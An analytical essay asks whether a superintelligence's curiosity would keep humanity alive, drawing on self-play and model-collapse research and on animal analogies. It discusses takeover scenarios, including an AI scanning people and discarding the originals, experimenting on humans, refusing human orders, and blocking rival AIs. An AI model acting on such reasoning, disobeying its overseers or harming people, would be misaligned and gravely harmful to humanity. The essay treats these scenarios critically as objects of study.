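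A superintelligence that could do the physics accurately enough might need no natural proteins as examples to design new ones. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a protein called Top7, whose shape nobody had seen in nature. They chose its sequence mainly by calculating how its atoms would attract and repel one another, though they drew on known protein structures to make those calculations work. The AI would still have to look at living cells to find out what a new protein would meet inside them.

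Researchers also still use AI to understand what nature has already produced. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million known proteins.

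In biology today, then, study still matters even as design improves. Researchers design new proteins with models that learned from existing ones, and each failed design gives them a reason to learn more about how cells work. Premise 5 describes a stage that biology has not reached and may not reach for a long time.

### Keeping a record or keeping the thing

The Evo models learned from files of DNA sequences, and they would have learned the same things if every virus whose sequence was in those files had since died out. An AI can need to know about a thing without needing it to keep existing, and much of the evidence in this section would remain if its source were lost.

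What the AI has to keep depends on which questions it will want to ask. For example, Brock and Freeze described their bacterium from Yellowstone and also deposited living cultures in a public collection, and researchers who later needed its enzyme got the bacterium from there. The description alone would have been useless to them, because nobody in the 1960s could have recorded the enzyme's gene. But the researchers didn't need the hot spring, which could have dried up in the meantime.

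An AI could keep records and samples of humanity using very few resources. A human genome has about three billion letters, at two bits each, so it takes up around 750 megabytes. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter observed that storing detailed scans of much of humanity would take few resources compared with those of the solar system. This makes an AI more likely to keep a record of humanity, but it also gives the AI less reason to keep humans around.

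Other contributors gave reasons why living people might be needed. One had interviewed Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Vinge said that it is very hard to get rid of every dependency on life, and that people are a kind of backup, because they would eventually build intelligent machines again if all the machines disappeared. The first point is sound for an early AI that relies on people to run mines and power stations, though it would weaken as machines took over that work. On the second point, people would be a worse backup than a copy of the AI buried on a distant moon. They would be useful only if a disaster destroyed every machine and spared the people, and only if the AI cared about being replaced by whatever they built next, which might have quite different goals.

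A commenter on *Living with AGI how to avoid extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses keeping people as emergency problem-solvers, in case their irrational insights and intuitive leaps succeed where the AI fails. The commenter warns that an AI that controlled people too tightly might destroy the qualities it was keeping them for. This would be a reason to give people some freedom as well as keep them alive. But the argument assumes that people have a useful ability that a superintelligence lacks and cannot build into anything else, which is hard to believe.

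Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a similar difficulty for the hope that AIs would keep people as trading partners. An AI could eliminate humans, create a better trading partner and trade with that instead. The same argument applies to any job that people might do for an AI, because the AI could make something that does it better. The argument does not apply to evidence about the human past, because an AI cannot make that evidence. But an AI can copy the evidence and keep it without keeping people.

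A copy or a replacement would not show the AI what the people now alive and their descendants will actually do. The AI can learn that only by letting them do it, and it would have a reason to find out only if it wanted to know about these people in particular, not just about minds or civilisations in general.

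## What present AI systems gain from human-made data and from data they make

Present AI systems learn both from things people made and from things they make themselves, so researchers can measure how much each kind helps them and which kind they favour when asked to choose. How much a kind of material helps a learner is relevant to instrumental interest, but it is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would find interesting for its own sake, because today's models are far weaker and mostly learn whatever their developers reward. Present systems also cannot show whether a superintelligence would want to know about particular people.

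### A program that learned Go from its own games

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, started by studying thousands of games between human players. DeepMind (2017) announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that did not use human games. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 after three days of training, and it came up with new moves.

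AlphaGo Zero's own games were more useful for its learning than existing human games, but the program still took the rules of Go from people. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the scientific paper about the program, makes an exception for these rules. They determine which moves are legal and who has won, and nothing else in the world affects the game, so a program that has them can produce as much evidence about good play as its computing power allows. Human games could have added only information about how people play, which AlphaGo Zero did not need.

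Few subjects are like this. There is no rulebook for working out what a drug will do to a patient or why a government fell, so a program can't learn these things by playing against itself.

### Language models that set their own problems

Computer programming is closer to Go, because running a program shows what it does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this to let a language model write its own exercises. The model proposes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The computer checks the model's answer.

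To choose good exercises, the model attempts each one several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for having proposed the exercise is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.875 for an exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times. It is zero for an exercise that the model always or never solves, which rules out the equivalents of the clock and the static in the earlier example. The reward is only a rough proxy for what the model learns, since a lucky guess on a hopeless exercise also counts as a success.

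Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code. Its average score on standard tests of coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and its mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points even though all the exercises were about programs. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6 on average. Larger models gained more. The 14-billion-parameter version improved by 13.2 points overall, and the 3-billion-parameter version by 5.7.

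The method did less for a model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 3.2 points from its own exercises and 4.5 from a set that people had selected. The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. All the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the exercises were in Python, a language that people designed.

Zhao and colleagues give a reason for their work that is close to premise 5. They write that if AI surpasses human intelligence, "tasks provided by humans may offer limited learning potential for a ...". Their results don't test this, but a small model in their study did learn more from its own exercises than similar models learned from human-made ones.

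Researchers have since tried to sustain this kind of improvement and extend it to tasks that a computer cannot check. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together: a challenger that sets tasks, a solver that attempts them, and a judge that scores the attempts. They compared the result with two earlier systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, all starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

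| System | Score where answers are checkable | Score on open-ended tasks | Last round that brought improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 | – |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | 2 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 2 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | 10, when training ended |

Chu and colleagues credit the judge, which keeps learning along with the other two models. When they froze it, progress levelled off after about three rounds, because the solver's answers had become too good for the judge to tell apart. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer. An answer assembled from easier parts should also beat one written in a single attempt.

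An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the answers in these pairs. It preferred the solver's answer 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, but between 70% and 80% later, so many of the labels the judge first learned from were wrong. This system also had a head start from people, because the challenger and solver began as a model trained on existing text, and the judge began as a model that other developers had trained to score answers.

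### How much help the systems still need

Systems that make their own material have trouble keeping it varied. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that a model told only in general terms to write diverse tasks keeps returning to a few likely patterns. Its developers therefore gave the model a subject, a type of conversation, and a number of software tools for each task. If the creation argument is right, a superintelligence would have to supply that variety itself.

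Bad tasks can also ruin a system. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one model proposed small Python programs and another predicted their output. When the researchers removed the filter that decided which proposed tasks entered training, the system collapsed and did not recover, whatever reward they used. It also collapsed with a tiny artificial language that had no ambiguous outputs, so Python's quirks were not the cause.

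Most of these exercises are also short. *LongZero* (2026) points out that to practise reasoning about a long document, a model must first write the document and keep it consistent with the question and answer. Making a world worth studying would presumably be harder.

Some developers have gone back to using existing data. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the system SPICE writes its questions and reference answers from existing documents, and R-Few uses labelled examples to guide what it generates. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that SPICE still depends on texts that people wrote, and concludes that fully self-driven improvement remains an open problem for language models.

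*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) predicts that a model that practised only with itself for long enough would drift away from standard human language, even if it had started by learning that language. The paper therefore considers such training unpromising for a system that has to communicate with people. This is a reason AI may continue to need human language data, but it applies only to an AI that wants to talk to people, or whose developers want it to.

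### Learning from programs alone

The systems above all began with models already trained on a large amount of text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead began with two small models whose parameters they set at random. One model, the generator, writes programs in a language with very few instructions. A simulated computer runs these programs to produce strings of bytes, and the other model, the learner, predicts each byte from the ones before it. Neither model trains on existing text, images or sound.

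Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. They rejected this because a program could score well by adding random bytes, the same weakness that the random screen exposed in curious agents. Instead, they reward output that would push the learner further in the direction of its recent learning. Output that the learner has mastered barely changes it, and noise pushes it in no consistent direction.

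They then tested the learner on real text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more computing power. The improvement followed the same kind of curve as it does for models trained directly on such material, and was about as steep. The learner could also learn some new tasks from examples, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers.

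The experiment supports the earlier point that a designer does not search at random. The learner improved much more slowly when the programs came from random sampling rather than from the generator. The generator had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Artificial grammars that people designed worked better than the generator's programs for predicting text and code, but considerably worse for images, music and speech.

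To explain why programs can teach a model about music, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a learner needs into universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, and contingent information, which is particular to one world. They suggest that prediction error *L* depends on them roughly as follows:

$$L = L_0 + k_1 N^{-\alpha} + k_2\, C^{-\beta} + k_3\, U^{-\gamma}$$

*L<sub>0</sub>* is the error that no learner could remove, *N* is the size of the model, *C* is the amount of contingent information it has, and *U* is the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. Suppose the first two terms add up to 0.5 bits per byte, the contingent term is 1.0 and the universal term is 1.6, with γ equal to 0.5. If the system makes a hundred times as much universal structure, the last term falls to 0.16 and the total error falls from 3.1 to 1.66. But no amount of data it makes will bring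 the total below 1.5, because the contingent term doesn't change.

This agrees with the tree-ring example, in which simulated trees could not reveal whether a real valley had a drought. Cowsik and colleagues say that facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with that world. They cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. If so, an AI might come to need human writing less for learning how to find patterns, and use it almost entirely to learn about people and their world.

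The formula is an interpretation of the results that nobody has tested separately. The models were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers also used scores on real text and DNA to choose some training settings, so a little information about the world did influence the training.

### When models imitate their own output

A system learning Go or programming can find its mistakes by applying the rules of the game or running the program. A model that only imitates text gets no such correction. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before, which researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

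When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 passages and writes 1,000 new ones for its successor, reproducing each kind of passage, on average, as often as it appeared in the original set. A kind that appeared once has about a 37% chance of being absent from the new set. If it is absent, the next model has no examples of it and cannot bring it back. If it survives, it can be lost the same way in the next round. The table shows the approximate chance that a given kind of passage is still present.

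| Share of the original passages | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 96% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 27% | 16% |

This example makes the favourable assumption that the model has no bias of its own. A model biased towards likely phrases would lose the rare passages faster, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

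The same thing happens to quantities such as height. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that when each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous model's curve, the variance shrinks towards zero until every sample is the same. With a standard variance estimate from 100 samples, each round reduces the variance by 1% on average, so it halves in about 69 rounds. For language, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the point where a model has lost all information about the original text, which leaves it with little linguistic diversity.

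One remedy is to keep the original data. In the example above, no passage could disappear if every later model also trained on the original 1,000 passages. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it.

Other researchers are less sure that this solves the problem. If each round adds 1,000 generated passages, the originals make up only one eleventh of the collection after ten rounds. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that so much generated data can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work that found collapse even with mixtures of real and generated data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026), a review, says that collapse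 is inevitable when models train only on generated data, that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it, and that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

This disagreement may be partly about words, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* notes that researchers use "model collapse" in different ways. Some would say a model has avoided collapse if it stops getting worse, even if it remains worse than one that never trained on generated text.

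These experiments show that imitations of data cannot replace the original data when the aim is to represent the existing world. The rare cases disappear first, and they may well be the ones from which a curious learner had most left to learn. But the experiments don't prove that AI will always need people, as is sometimes claimed, because a stored copy of the original data prevents the loss, and an AI could keep that copy without keeping people. Losing rare human moves also doesn't matter for a Go program, provided it can still win.

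### Which text language models favour

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer things a language model has described over things a person has described. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then saw both descriptions of each item, in both orders, and had to recommend one. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices for texts by two of the models, without knowing who had written what.

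| Item and writer of the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The models chose the AI text more often than people did in every case except films that GPT-3.5 had described. This difference suggests that the models were biased towards AI text, not just that the AI text was better. However, only six people judged each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call the human part of the study preliminary.

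A model's preference for AI-written text is a preference for what it makes only if it wrote the text itself. For another company's model, a text by GPT-4 is as much a found thing as a text by a person. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether the models favoured their own writing over that of other models. The pooled difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true difference may be zero. The model that liked a set of texts best was its writer in only four of the 15 sets (five writers, three types of item), and chance alone would give three. The analysis would very probably have detected a difference of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

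The models' preferences were also often weak. In the runs that recorded the order of the texts, order alone typically decided the choice for about 40% of items. Żatuchin discusses an older experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models did seem to favour passages they had written themselves. But those passages repeated the answer the model would already have given, so the models may have favoured them only because the answers matched.

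Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written the texts, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship as such. Another possible explanation is familiarity, since Żatuchin cites work showing that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. If that is the cause, the preference is nearly the opposite of curiosity, because text that a model can already predict would score low on any of the measures of interest described earlier.

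The models were also choosing what to recommend to a customer or a researcher, which is different from choosing what to learn more about. Laurito and colleagues worried that AI systems may treat human writers unfairly, and their study is better evidence for that than for the idea that such systems would find people dull.

### What models do when left free

Szeider's experiment, which gave six models no task, comes closer to testing interest. What they chose to do depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all three of their runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature in all three. In four runs, other models treated themselves as experimental subjects. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle and called this a "fascinating result".

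The human operator was the only person the models could question. Claude Sonnet 4 sent 8.3 messages per run on average, and o3 sent 0.7. o3 had a project to finish that had little to do with the operator, so its low average doesn't show that it found people boring. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. If small differences in training can decide whether a model designs algorithms or writes philosophy, later systems may also differ in what they find interesting.

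### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Some developers have deliberately given AI systems a standard for what is interesting. A system that chooses its own tasks needs such a standard because some tasks it can learn aren't worth doing. A robot that has stacked three blocks could go on to stack four, then five, and learn a little each time without ever doing anything a person would find interesting. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The paper argues that such a model has absorbed human notions of what is interesting from its human-generated training data, even though people find these notions very hard to define.

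The successor system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also makes the tasks. A language model looks at a few earlier tasks and writes code for a new one, including its simulated world. The system then finds the most similar tasks in its archive, and a language model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. *OMNI-EPIC* likens this to researchers checking the literature before they publish an idea.

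These systems take their standard from people, so they are the closest thing today to an AI that shares human tastes, the case where premise 2 is weakest. But *OMNI-EPIC* applies that standard to tasks that an AI has written, and each new task must differ from those already in the archive. A system could therefore have human tastes and still spend all its time on things it had made.

A system's standard can also start from human judgments and later depart from them. Chu and colleagues' system improved for longer when its judge kept learning from the answers of the models it judged. Developers who wanted a system to keep finding new things worth doing would have a similar reason to let its sense of what is interesting change, and that sense might then end up far from the human one it started with.

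## Whether being interesting would keep people alive and well

Suppose the creation argument fails and a superintelligence still finds people more interesting than anything it can make. How it treats them would then depend on what it wants to know. It could leave them free, keep them for study, copy them as data, or redesign them to be more interesting.

| Outcome | What the AI wants to know | What happens to people now alive |
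|---|---|---|
| Left free | How people develop when nobody interferes | They live as they choose, at their own risk |
| Kept for study | How people respond to conditions the AI sets | They live under those conditions |
| Copied as data | What people are like, or were like | The AI may have no use for them once it has the copy |
| Redesigned | How interesting people could become | The AI alters them or replaces them with altered people |

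Musk hopes for the first outcome. The other three require no malice, and an AI could combine them, for example by copying everyone before it began the redesign.

### Why scientists' interest is bad for fruit flies

Scott Alexander sums up the problem in Astral Codex Ten by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. Geneticists have studied fruit flies for over a century, and one of their main methods is to damage a gene and see what goes wrong. This doesn't endanger the species, since laboratories breed it constantly, but it can harm the individual flies whose genes are damaged.

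An AI that wanted only to learn would prefer human flourishing to human suffering only if flourishing taught it more. Alexander suggests that it might find suffering more interesting, or let half the world flourish while the other half suffered as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. Suffering can be informative. Much of what neurologists first learned about the brain came from patients with injuries. They had to wait for such patients because they were unwilling to injure anyone, but a merely curious AI could cause the injuries it wanted to study.

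Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then simulate people in any situation it liked. If crude simulations were enough, it might use something like the residents in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and learn what it could from simulations before losing interest in the subject.

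Simulated people would also save time. If the AI ran them at a thousand times normal speed, it could watch a thousand years of simulated history in one year and restart that history from any point. It would still need to compare the simulated people with real ones to check that they behaved correctly, but a sample of real people would be enough.

Alexander says he doesn't know whether the copies would be conscious, and that the AI wouldn't care. If they are, the AI would still be experimenting on conscious beings, and it could delete them or run the same bad day again as often as it found useful.

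Alexander points out that if an AI built to follow orders started vivisecting people, Musk could tell it to stop, but an AI built only to be curious would have no reason to obey him.

### Hens, cattle and relics

An AI might find that no simulation or substitute was as good as living people. Hens are in roughly this position, because people have no more efficient way to make eggs. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that factory farm managers, who cared mainly about the number of eggs, kept hens in terrible conditions because that was cheapest. They add that farmers bred hens to lay faster, and bred meat chickens with breasts so large that some of them cannot walk. Even farmers who are friendlier to their cattle don't let them choose their own mates, because the value of the next generation depends on the choice.

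Some people press farms to treat chickens better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this pressure comes from caring about chickens, since someone who wants only cheap eggs has no reason to apply it. They expect that an AI that valued people for their symmetry, their truths or anything else they produced would likewise have no reason to treat them well. If companies learn to make beef without cattle, as several are trying to do, there will be far fewer cattle.

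However, a miserable hen's eggs are about as good to eat as a contented hen's, whereas an AI that was curious about friendship or politics could not learn much about either from people in cages. It would have to leave more of human life intact than a farmer leaves of a hen's, though how much more would depend on what it was curious about. It might still breed people to suit its interests while giving them fairly natural surroundings. If it liked feuds, for example, it could breed unusually vengeful people and raise them in an otherwise ordinary town.

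An AI might instead value people as part of its own history. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the same supplement that it could preserve our brains in amber, or store a file of how our atoms were arranged. A relic is valuable for what it already is, so a curator tries to keep it from changing. Alexander describes a similar danger, in which an AI curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would only complicate what it was studying.

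Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible way they know of for people to go on living after a superintelligence takes over. The AI's probes meet distant aliens, who buy a copy of such a file and use this record of Earth to run digital humans for their own purposes. The people in this alien zoo could then debate whether everyone had really died. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending, and nothing in it depends on what the people would want.

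### An observer who has reason not to interfere

Musk's case is stronger if the AI wants to see what people do when left to themselves, because it could not find that out while steering them. The primatologist Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees in a forest and discovered that they make tools. She could not have learned how wild chimpanzees live by watching them in cages. If the AI already controlled the Sun's output, watching people this way would also take very little from its other projects.

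Curiosity about undisturbed people could still leave most people disturbed. Suppose the AI wants to compare *k* different treatments with no treatment at all, using a fixed number of people who all vary to a similar degree. It gets the most precise comparisons by making the untreated group √*k* times as large as each treated group, so the share of people it leaves alone is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{k}}$$

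With one treatment, it leaves half of them alone. With 100 treatments it leaves about 9% alone, and with 10,000 only about 1%.

This assumes that the AI can keep the groups apart. On one planet, people would find out what was happening to other groups and change their behaviour, so no group would be undisturbed. If the AI was interested in how humanity develops as a whole, it would have only one humanity to watch and could not spare any part of it for experiments. It might then experiment only on copies and leave the living alone. Curiosity alone seems unlikely to produce a better result for the living, though this one would be terrible for the copies if they were conscious.

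Even this observer would have no reason to help anyone. If it wanted to know how people cope with a new plague, it would not cure the plague. Alexander quotes Musk as hoping for "an age of plenty where there is no shortage of goods and services", but an AI that provided this would be changing human life more than any experimenter has. It could still watch how people lived with plenty, but it would provide plenty only if it wanted them to have it or found that more interesting than watching them go without. It would probably also interfere if people tried to build a rival.

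### Chimpanzees in the wild

Musk told Patel that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees, and Patel asked whether similar treatment was the best humans could hope for. According to Patel's transcript, Musk replied that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation. He said Iain Banks's Culture novels were probably the closest thing to a good future. In those books, vastly superior AIs look after people and let them live much as they please. Looking after people in this way takes goodwill as well as curiosity.

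Musk has also used the comparison as a warning. He told Axios in an earlier interview that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed all the others "into a very small habitat". According to 凤凰网, he also told Isaacson that people could not give orders to a superintelligence, just as chimpanzees cannot give orders to people.

The record on chimpanzees fits the warning about habitat better than the reassurance about protected zones. In *Pan troglodytes*, Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016) assessed the species as Endangered for the Red List, the main international register of threatened species, as every Red List assessment since 1996 had done. They suspected that the population would fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050. Their estimates for the four subspecies add up to about 345,000 to 470,000 animals, or roughly one chimpanzee for every 20,000 people.

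The western subspecies has done worst. Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017) reports that the decline took about 25 years and that the Red List now classes the subspecies as Critically Endangered. Humle and colleagues consider it almost certainly gone from Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo.

Every country where chimpanzees live bans killing or capturing them, yet Humle and colleagues call poaching the greatest threat to most of them. Hunters usually kill chimpanzees for meat when they happen to meet them, and logging roads take hunters into forests that were once hard to reach. Farmers and companies clear other forests for crops, and about 42% of the African apes' range is suitable for oil palms. These people want the meat or the land, and few of them have anything against chimpanzees. They continue because nobody with the power to stop them cares enough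 to do so.

Most great apes also live outside the protected zones that Musk mentioned. Scientific American's *Great Apes’ Biggest Threat Is Human Activity, Not Habitat Loss* reports an estimate that only 11% live in national parks or reserves. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Gorillas and chimpanzees* reports that about 20% of the gorillas and chimpanzees in another large survey live in protected areas.

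Protected areas often help chimpanzees. In western Uganda, chimpanzees are losing forest at many sites, but Humle and colleagues found their numbers relatively stable in the protected areas. Scientific interest has probably contributed to such protection. Gombe, in Tanzania, became a national park in 1968, eight years after Goodall began her research there. Poachers also tend to avoid places where researchers work every day.

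But even the chimpanzees that interest people most are not safe. eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era* reports that the population at Gombe, one of the most intensively studied, fell from about 150 in 1960 to about 77 in 2024. Disease is the main threat, and farms and settlements have cut the park off from other chimpanzee habitats. After a meeting in June 2019, forty chimpanzee researchers said that the groups they studied had gradually become isolated in "forest ghettos".

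People are also destroying some of what makes chimpanzees interesting. A report on the researchers' meeting describes a study of 31 learned behaviours, such as cracking nuts and fishing for termites, in nearly 150 communities. The more people had intruded on an area, the less the chimpanzees' behaviour varied. The report also recalls the anthropologist Irven DeVore's remark that if we met a creature in space that shared 98% of our genes, we would spend enormous sums studying it, but we are letting such creatures die out on Earth.

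Gorillas show how much a species' survival can depend on deliberate protection. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Artenschutz* (2026), there were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas in the 1980s, and their numbers have grown since then because of intensive conservation work. Eastern lowland gorillas have declined by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, because of poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. Scientists have no obvious reason to find them much less interesting than mountain gorillas. Interest has helped mountain gorillas in one way, since tourists pay well to see them and this gives governments and local people a reason to guard them, but a superintelligence would not need that money.

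Interest is hard to separate from moral concern in these cases, because many people who study apes come to care about them. Goodall, for example, became a campaigner for chimpanzees. This somewhat supports Musk, but it relies on a human tendency to grow fond of what we watch closely, which a curious AI might not have.

### Chimpanzees in the laboratory

American laboratories kept chimpanzees because studying them was informative. In December 2010 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, asked the Institute of Medicine whether research still required chimpanzees. A year later the institute replied that most current biomedical use of them was unnecessary.

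Collins (2011), in *Statement by NIH Director Dr. Francis Collins*, accepted the institute's three conditions for any further research on chimpanzees: the knowledge had to be necessary for public health; researchers had to have no other way to get it, including ethical research on people; and the chimpanzees had to live in surroundings like those in nature. Chimpanzees' likeness to us made researchers want to experiment on them, but it was also a reason to stop. Collins wrote that this closeness gives "exceptional insights into human biology" and also calls for special consideration and respect.

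NIH decided in June 2013 to cut this research sharply and keep only 50 chimpanzees in reserve. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, as wild ones already were. According to the Jane Goodall Institute's *NIH Announces End to Chimpanzee Research Program* (2015), scientists could then do invasive research on captive chimpanzees only if they could prove it would benefit wild ones. On 17 November 2015, Collins announced that NIH would no longer support biomedical research on chimpanzees and that the last 50 could retire.

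NIH (2015) gave two main reasons, the new listing and a much lower demand for chimpanzees in research. Demand had fallen partly because new methods had replaced chimpanzees in several fields, which sounds like fading interest, and partly because of the rules. NIH had accepted the institute's conditions in 2011, at least the third of which was there for the animals' sake, and had approved no new biomedical projects on chimpanzees since June 2013. Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees* quotes Collins describing a five-year effort to weigh the benefits and risks of such research. The conditions seem to have come from moral concern, and the new methods made them easier to accept.

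Moral concern mattered even more once the research was over. NIH planned to move the chimpanzees to a sanctuary as space became available, taking into account each one's health and social group. This would cost money and produce little medical knowledge, so an agency that cared only about knowledge would have had no reason to do it.

NIH also said it would continue to support research on other primates. Those animals stay in laboratories because they are still useful to science. The chimpanzees left laboratories partly because scientists needed them less, and they had somewhere to go because people cared about them.

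### The great auk

The great auk was a large flightless seabird, once abundant across the North Atlantic. Sailors and hunters killed most of them for meat, oil and feathers. According to the Natural History Museum in London, a 1775 petition to stop the slaughter had no effect on the fishermen and whalers who were destroying the largest colony, in Newfoundland. Interest in the birds played a part only in the last stage of the killing.

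By the early 1800s, the few remaining great auk colonies were off Iceland. As the birds became rarer, collectors and museums paid more for them. Audubon's *The extinction of The Great Auk* reports that nearly fifty were living on the island of Eldey in 1835, and that museums soon began collecting them. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2017), in *An ‛Aukward’ Tale*, describe several expeditions to Eldey, up to 1841, that caught birds to sell. After three years with no recorded catch, Carl Siemsen paid for another expedition to look for survivors. It reached Eldey between 2 and 5 June 1844 and found two birds with an egg. The men killed both birds, and the egg was left broken.

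These are the last great auks whose killing is confirmed. Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues (2026), in *When dates disagree*, estimate from reported sightings that a few may have survived in the Northwest Atlantic until about 1860.

People could wipe out the great auk without hating it, because collectors wanted skins and a dead bird supplied one. Rarity raised the price hunters got for killing the last birds, though it might also have been a reason to protect them. Suppose a pair would supply ten skins over the years if everyone left it alone, and two if someone killed it now. A hunter with sole control of the island would wait. But if there was a 90% chance that a rival would take the birds first, waiting would yield only one skin on average, so he would kill them now.

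A single superintelligence would be like the hunter with sole control, and it would know better than to destroy the only living source of something it wanted. The auk's extinction is a closer parallel to the future Schmidhuber expects, with trillions of competing AIs. If several of them wanted people as specimens, each might take as many as it could before the others did.

About 80 great auk skins survive, and scientists are still learning from them. Thomas and colleagues compared DNA from the last two birds' organs, which are kept in Copenhagen, with DNA from five skins that might have belonged to them. They matched the male to a skin in Brussels, but the female's skin is still missing. Their related work on 41 birds indicates that the species remained genetically diverse until its extinction. People have stayed interested in the great auk for more than 180 years since that expedition without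 needing a living one.

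## Reasons to value what exists that do not depend on its being interesting

The collectors who paid for the last great auks, killed on Eldey, wanted skins and got them. Most people who hear the story still think something was lost. If they are right, the birds had final value, meaning they were valuable for their own sake and not for what they yielded.

A thought experiment separates this kind of value from interest. Suppose a village of 500 people has a medieval church and, beyond the houses, a marsh that nobody has ever drained or planted. One night someone painlessly removes all of it, including the people, and puts in its place another village, church and marsh that are more interesting by every measure. Nobody elsewhere ever finds out. If interest were all that mattered, the swap would be pure gain. Philosophers who think otherwise disagree about what is lost, and the arguments for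 valuing the villagers, the church and the marsh are different.

### Dignity and price

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant divides things of worth into those that have a price and those that have a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, while wit, lively imagination and humour have a "fancy price" because people enjoy them without needing them.

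Musk hopes that a superintelligent AI would preserve humanity because it finds us interesting. If that were its only reason, it would have no reason to keep us once it could make something more interesting, just as an audience that values a comedian only for being funny has no reason to stay when it finds someone funnier.

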